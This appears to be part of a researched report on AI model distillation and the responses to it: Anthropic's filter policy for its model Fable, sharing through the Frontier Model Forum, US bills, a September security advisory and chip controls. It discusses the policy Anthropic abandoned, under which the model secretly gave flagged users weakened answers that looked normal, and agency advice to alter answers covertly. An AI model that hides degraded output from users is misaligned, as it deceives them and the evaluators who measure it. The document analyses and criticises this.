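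The way Anthropic disclosed the policy made the suspicion worse. In its launch post, Anthropic listed the subjects that Fable's filters covered and promised to tell users whenever a filter acted. The list left out frontier development, the one subject the promise did not apply to.

Ending the secrecy did not satisfy everyone. Anthropic still restricts these requests, so Howard's complaint about unequal access to the best model stands. Willison wanted the company to drop the restriction altogether. Lambert, who had asked why Anthropic didn't use a visible filter for AI research, praised the company for quickly adopting one but wrote that this did not fully repair the broken trust.

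### Refusal, visible fallback and hidden change

| Response | What the attacker learns | What the attacker receives | Effect on a wrongly flagged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The filter caught this request | No answer | Gets no help, but can appeal or go elsewhere |
| Visible fallback | The filter caught this request | An answer from a weaker model | Gets a usable answer and knows its source |
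| Hidden change | Nothing directly | A weakened answer that looks normal | May rely on a bad answer and has no reason to appeal |

Anthropic now uses the first two. In its apps, Fable falls back to an Opus model automatically. The API blocks the request by default and returns a reason, but developers can choose to have an Opus model answer instead.

Falling back to Opus 4.8 serves honest users better than refusing, but it also gives distillers answers to train on, which a refusal does not. Those answers are still worth collecting, since Opus 4.8 scored 88.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 95.0 for Fable. US security agencies have accused Z.ai of distilling Opus 4.8 itself.

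A notice also helps honest users and attackers in much the same way, since either can try again after seeing it. Another reader of the LessWrong essay asked Fable about a debugging tool, and the cybersecurity filter sent the question to Opus. The reader opened a new conversation, explained what had happened, and got Fable's help.

Whether a hidden filter is better for honest users than a visible one depends on how many more mistakes the visible filter makes and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the visible filter wrongly flags ten times as many requests, and each switch to Opus wastes five minutes of the user's time. The hidden filter then does less total harm only if its mistakes waste less than 50 minutes each on average. A misleading answer about a short calculation might waste less time than that, but a subtle fault in a training program could waste days. This comparison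 also leaves out the time that users who are never flagged spend checking their answers for sabotage.

### Would notifying evaluators be enough?

According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, US security agencies advised providers in September 2026 to send suspected distillers to weaker models without telling them, and to alter the answers given to confirmed distillers. But the agencies said providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes.

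This differs from Anthropic's abandoned policy because it targets accounts that seem to be distilling, whatever they ask about. A professor with a question about training infrastructure would be less likely to get a worse answer.

It meets the evaluators' objection only in part, because the provider has to know who the evaluators are. Some use ordinary accounts so that they see what ordinary customers see, and academics who measure a model for a single paper may also be unknown to the provider. A general warning that some answers have changed would not help evaluators much either, since they need to know which answers to exclude from their results.

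The exception does not help wrongly flagged customers. When distillation is rare, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false flags, so if a provider secretly gave worse answers to everyone it flagged, most of those customers would be innocent. Waiting for a second kind of evidence would avoid most of these mistakes, but the few innocent customers still affected would have no way to find out.

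## Joint action by companies and governments

A distiller rarely needs one particular company's model. When OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to distil, Moonshot reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta. This comes from an unnamed source who spoke to Reuters in November 2026, according to a Russian summary of the Reuters report, *США могут вдвое замедлить выпуск китайских ИИ-моделей, по данным Reuters* (2026). Moonshot may only have moved more of its distillation to models it already used, since US security agencies had already accused it of distilling several of Google's Gemini models.

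A distiller who can switch between models pays the price of the cheapest suitable one. Suppose a million tokens of usable training data cost $5 from provider A, $7 from provider B and $12 from provider C. If A's defences raise its price to $50, the distiller moves to B and pays $7. A has lost its distillers, but their costs have risen by only 40 per cent. Distillers will have to pay $50 only if all three providers improve their defences.

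### What shared signals would change

Distillers also spread their requests across providers to avoid detection. Suppose a reseller uses one payment card for accounts with three providers and sends 40 of a distiller's questions to each. As in the earlier example, a distiller is 1.1 times as likely as an ordinary customer to ask each question, and one account in 10,000 belongs to a distiller. From its 40 questions, each provider would put the chance of distillation at about 0.5 per cent. If the providers matched the card and combined their evidence, the 120 questions would raise the chance to 90 per cent.

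Sharing also shortens the useful life of false identities. If a reseller uses a $20 identity at three providers in turn, and each bans it after a million tokens, the identity adds about $6.70 to the cost of each million tokens. If the first provider warns the other two, the identity is useless after the first million and adds $20.

Sharing blacklists would also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly bans a customer, that customer can currently go to a competitor, but a shared blacklist could shut them out of every leading model at once. Companies can reduce this risk by treating another company's warning as one piece of evidence and checking it against their own records.

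### The Frontier Model Forum

Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities (the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*). The threat information can include likely culprits, methods of attack and technical indicators (the Forum's *Progress Update*). Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect distillation (The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*).

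In June the Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They include the three big cloud platforms that sell access to other developers' models. CNAS pointed out that xAI, the developer of Grok, was not a member, and US agencies have since named Grok among the distilled models. CNAS also wants the Forum to admit commercial routing services, whose records could connect a campaign's scattered requests. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other leading AI developers.

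CNAS proposes that companies compare suspicious prompts without revealing them. Each company would convert the prompts into hashes, short codes computed from the text, and add the hashes to a shared database. If two companies submitted the same hash, they would know that both had received the same prompt. Technology companies already share hashes of terrorist images and videos in this way.

This would work best against a distiller who sends the same questions to several models. With an ordinary hash, changing a single character produces a completely different code, so CNAS suggests also looking for similar hashes, which requires a type of hash that gives similar texts similar codes. A distiller could still avoid detection by sending different questions to each provider. Honest researchers who run the same public test on several models would also produce many matches.

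### Antitrust and privacy law

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, including the Forum's members. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites a Bloomberg report that companies share only limited information about distillation because they are unsure what the law allows. The article argues that courts would probably accept narrow exchanges of security information, but that cautious company lawyers will want to examine each case, which takes time. Jointly banning customers would carry more legal risk than sharing facts, because competitors can break the law by agreeing whom to refuse.

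Companies once had the same antitrust worry about sharing information on hackers. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that properly designed sharing should not raise antitrust concerns, and in 2015 Congress passed an exemption. CNAS and Just Security want the two agencies to issue similar guidance for distillation. The existing rules don't clearly cover it, because distillers misuse a commercial service instead of breaking into a network.

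Privacy law also complicates sharing, because the Stored Communications Act limits which customer messages and records providers may disclose. One exception lets a provider disclose information to protect its own "rights or property", but it is unclear whether this covers regular sharing across an industry. For example, OpenAI might reasonably disclose an account's details to stop that account from distilling GPT-6, but might have a weaker case for disclosing them to protect Claude. CNAS recommends guidance that would allow companies to share account indicators, network addresses, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts, but not the prompts themselves. Guidance can only clarify the exception, so Congress would have to act to widen it.

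The Forum's director also asked for clearer rules in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a House subcommittee (Meserole, 2026). Besides antitrust, he mentioned export-control law and the possibility that information could become public after companies give it to the government. He advised officials to strengthen existing channels instead of building new ones.

### The White House memorandum

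The White House set out its first policy on distillation on April 23, 2026, in a memorandum known as NSTM-4. In it, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign organisations, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models. He promised the administration would tell companies about the methods and people involved, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign distillers accountable.

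The State Department reportedly told its diplomats the next day to raise the matter with other governments, and it sent a formal protest to Beijing.

Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, expected these steps to make some difference but not to stop the distillers. They reminded him of the ineffective measures the United States had used during two decades of Chinese intellectual property theft. He was most disappointed that the memorandum left out restrictions on computer chips, which he considered the government's strongest tool. He suspected that officials wanted to avoid a quarrel over chips before President Trump's meeting with President Xi Jinping, due about two weeks later.

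### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Congress has considered going further. On April 15 Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. It defines a model extraction attack as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The attacker must also do at least one of three things:

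- get around the owner's access controls or regional limits
- use false or unauthorised credentials
- break terms of service that specifically forbid training on the model's outputs.

Officials could infer the queries' purpose from their volume, timing and coordination, or from a match with another model's development schedule. Training that the owner permits would not count.

The bill would give the State Department 180 days to identify foreign attackers and the resellers that supply them with accounts. The department would publish a list of the attackers. A government committee would vote on adding attackers and resellers to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Exporters need a licence to send controlled American goods to a company on the Entity List, and the government usually refuses to grant one. The president could also freeze any property that attackers and resellers hold in the United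 States. Just Security supports leaving this optional, because the president can then offer to hold back sanctions if a company stops distilling.

In the bill as introduced, the vote on the Entity List covers only attacks that happen after the first assessment is complete. The vote is due 210 days after the bill becomes law, so if the assessment takes the full 180 days, the committee would consider about a month of activity. The campaigns of 2025 and 2026 could still lead to frozen property, but not to a listing through this vote.

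Anyone who breaks the terms of service counts as an attacker, even if they used their real name. The penalties apply to any foreign person or organisation that carries out an attack, not only to those in China or Russia. A European university that repeated Stanford's Alpaca experiment in breach of the teacher model's terms could therefore appear on the public list, while an American university that did the same could not. The model's owner would also write the terms that define the offence, and might be protecting itself from a competitor.

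The bill may not cover people who buy recorded conversations, because it defines an attack by how the attacker queries the model, and these buyers send no queries. It does cover resellers who knowingly help foreign attackers get around regional limits. It exempts services that hide a user's location so that people in places like China can use the internet freely.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 22. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that carrying it out would cost about $35 million by 2031. Just Security thought Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. H.R. 8283 had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging its passage. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early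 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### The September advisory

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government probably knew.

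The agencies went further than the AI companies had, calling distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement" to it. They based this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but billions of tokens is not an enormous amount for a large developer. The American non-profit behind Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning alone. The campaigns could have been very useful without being the main reason for the six companies' progress.

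#### Checking the dates

The advisory names the American models that each company allegedly distilled and, in most cases, the Chinese models that allegedly benefited. The models' release dates show which of these claims are possible.

| Company | The agencies' claim | What the release dates show |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Distilled 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 | Three came out after mid-2025, and most came out after the original R1 |
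| Moonshot | Used GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 | GPT-4o came out 14 months before K2, but Fable 5 only 37 days before K3 |
| MiniMax | Used several models, including Gemini 3 Pro, to improve M2 in late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro came out three weeks after M2, so it could have helped only a later version |
| Alibaba | Distilled Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 | Possible |
| StepFun | Distilled nine models in late 2025 and early 2026 for Step 4 | Possible, since the newest came out in December 2025 |
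| Z.ai | Distilled GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 | Possible |

The case against DeepSeek has the most serious problems. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The agencies' list includes Claude 3.7, which came out in February 2025, and Grok 4, which came out in July. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 followed in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, after the stated period had ended. Of the models whose names are clear, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o existed when DeepSeek trained the original R1. (OpenAI has never released models called "GPT-4 Mini" or "GPT-4 Nano", which are also on the list.)

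DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and V3 several times later that year. The agencies may have meant these versions and given the wrong end date. If so, most of their list does not concern the original R1, which made DeepSeek famous.

They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure comes from DeepSeek's V3 technical report, which stated that it covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data.

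One of the models on Moonshot's list, gpt-oss-20b, is an OpenAI model that anyone can download and use under a permissive licence. Training on its outputs would normally be allowed.

These errors suggest that the agencies compiled the advisory carelessly, but they don't show that the campaigns never happened. Five of the six companies also appear in Anthropic's accounts of distillation, and the claims about the sixth, StepFun, are consistent with the release dates. The advisory is weakest as evidence of which Chinese models benefited.

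#### Warning signs and countermeasures

According to Help Net Security, the advisory's warning signs include accounts that run continuously, new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum usage, single subscriptions with as much traffic as a large company, groups of accounts that act together, and sudden changes in identifying metadata.

These signs would help find resellers who share one subscription among many customers. They would help less against a campaign like the one Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, in which accounts averaged about 26 requests a day. When Moonshot forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude, the traffic probably rose and fell with their working hours. Honest programmers can also show the first sign if they leave an AI agent working overnight.

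The agencies recommend making answers to suspected distillers less useful by limiting the depth of reasoning, varying the route to a correct answer, or making the style inconsistent. The evidence is stronger for the first method than for the last. In Jiang's tests, removing the reasoning hindered the student model in maths, but paraphrasing did not. The agencies also report that distillers run quality checks to detect such countermeasures and automatically switch to another access route when a provider blocks them.

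They also suggest differential privacy, which adds controlled noise so that a system's outputs reveal little about any single record in its data but preserve general patterns. A distiller mostly wants those patterns, so to stop one the provider would need to add enough noise to damage the answers.

The agencies' third recommendation is that model developers, cloud platforms and routing services share internet addresses, domains, query volumes and timing patterns. This addresses the problem of scattered evidence more directly than the other measures do, but it depends on the legal guidance that companies have been requesting.

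### Proposals for sanctions

CNAS wants the government to punish resellers first. The government would put foreign resellers and negligent routing services on the Entity List, ask other countries to prosecute people who sell false credentials, and warn banks about the trade. CNAS also calls for an executive order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the president restrict foreign transactions after declaring an emergency. The order would freeze the resellers' property and forbid American companies to supply AI services to the Chinese developers. If the developers continued distilling, the government would freeze their property too.

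Just Security proposes putting the developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List first, and later targeting resellers and individual executives and engineers. Developers are in one respect easier to deter than resellers, because they have products, investors and reputations to protect, while a reseller can reopen under a new name. But companies on the list can evade restrictions too. According to the risk-analysis company Kharon, some Chinese technology firms set up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed. The US has suspended a rule that would automatically cover majority-owned subsidiaries until November 2026, as part of a trade truce with China.

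The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, suggests using a 2022 law against the theft of trade secrets. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* explains that the president would have to impose at least five of twelve possible sanctions on anyone found to have taken part in a serious theft. The law could also apply to resellers that gave the thieves significant support. The government first used the law in February 2026.

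IAPS acknowledges that treating a model's capabilities as a trade secret would be a new legal interpretation. A company would struggle to argue that answers it sells to millions of people are secret, though it would have a better case for hidden reasoning traces. Just Security advises against starting with this law because the other sanctions would have much the same effect with a stronger legal basis. IAPS also proposes a national standard for defences against distillation, which would mainly help smaller providers that lack the expertise to design their own.

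#### Model access and export controls

Adding a developer to the Entity List could bar American companies from selling it chips, but would not stop it from using Claude or GPT. The Commerce Department's export rules apply to "items" such as chips and software, and CNAS explains that the department does not currently count cloud computing or answers from an API as items.

Placing a company on the Entity List may not stop it from distilling other companies' models. The Commerce Department added Z.ai in January 2025 for helping China's military to modernise, yet the September advisory accuses it of distilling billions of tokens by mid-2026.

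CNAS supports the Remote Access Security Act, a separate bill that would let the department regulate remote access to controlled technology. An emergency order could also close the gap. In June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, so officials evidently believed they could already restrict access to a particular model.

Closing the gap would have little effect on the usual methods of distillation, because distillers already hide their identities to get around the companies' own bans on Chinese customers. A legal ban would matter more to cloud platforms and routing services, which could face penalties for failing to check their customers.

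### Chip controls and remote computing

Distillation saves a developer some research and data collection, but the developer still needs chips to train the student model, so Anthropic and CNAS regard limits on chips as part of the response to distillation. In January 2026, however, the US government relaxed its policy on exports of two advanced chips to Chinese commercial buyers, from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review.

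Chinese developers can also rent chips in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. The Russian summary of Reuters's report puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Some existing providers have until February 17, 2027, to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

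A rough calculation shows which stages of training the rule affects. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. Suppose a distiller fine-tunes a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token, like R1, on 100 billion tokens of Claude's answers:

6 × 37 billion × 100 billion ≈ 2.2 × 10²² operations

Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 750 H100s would finish this in about 21 hours. A distiller can therefore do a lot of supervised fine-tuning with fewer chips than the rule covers. Pre-training a large new model takes far more computing power, and long reinforcement learning runs can too.

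Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expected defences against distillation to slow updates to existing models in the near term, and limits on remote computing to delay the large training runs behind new flagship models.

The first signs of both effects appeared in November. People familiar with Z.ai told Reuters that its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, had missed its planned November release (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). One partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. A person familiar with Moonshot said the company expected the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

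This evidence is useful because it comes from the distillers' side, whereas most earlier claims about the defences came from the companies that built them. But the sources are anonymous, and a model with about 3 trillion parameters could be late for many reasons. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, the same month. The estimate for Moonshot concerns computing power, so it is weak evidence about distillation.

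The rule will affect some developers more than others. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while other Chinese companies combine Nvidia chips with domestic ones. Chinese chips are not yet an easy substitute for Nvidia's. Uren reports that DeepSeek's V4 model was significantly delayed after the company tried to train it on Huawei's processors and had to return to Nvidia's.

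### Objections to government action

American courts and police have little power over people in China, and Just Security concedes that criminal charges against them would be hard to enforce. Sanctions on named companies also miss other developers who train on those companies' models. If one Chinese company distils Claude and publishes the resulting model, others can distil that model without querying Claude.

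Sanctions could also hurt Americans. Industry groups have warned that the House bill would burden cloud companies with extra checks on customers. If the government froze a Chinese developer's property, American businesses that built products on its open models might not know whether they could keep using those models. Just Security recommends licences and transition periods to limit the disruption.

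The American developers have a commercial interest in these measures. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that they worry about losing customers to cheaper imitations. They also supply much of the evidence against those competitors. The House bill would at least require the government to make its own assessment. That assessment would be more convincing if officials published enough detail for outsiders to check, since the mistakes in the September advisory show that government agencies can get basic facts wrong.

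Fedasiuk (2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*) argues for punishing the fraud instead of distillation itself. This would protect researchers and competitors who use their own names, even if they break a provider's terms. Fraud would also be easier for officials to prove, because false identities and stolen cards are clearer evidence than prompts whose purpose has to be inferred.

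### China's response and the lack of sanctions

China's embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander". In July the Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures against any sanctions.

Just Security notes that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, as it has before, and that the United States has very little capacity to process heavy rare earths, which many advanced products need. Beijing could not hurt American AI companies much directly, because they do little business in China.

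The US government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026), and no such listing was known by early December. The November rule on remote computing applies to Chinese companies whether or not they have distilled an American model, so a company that stops distilling is still subject to it.
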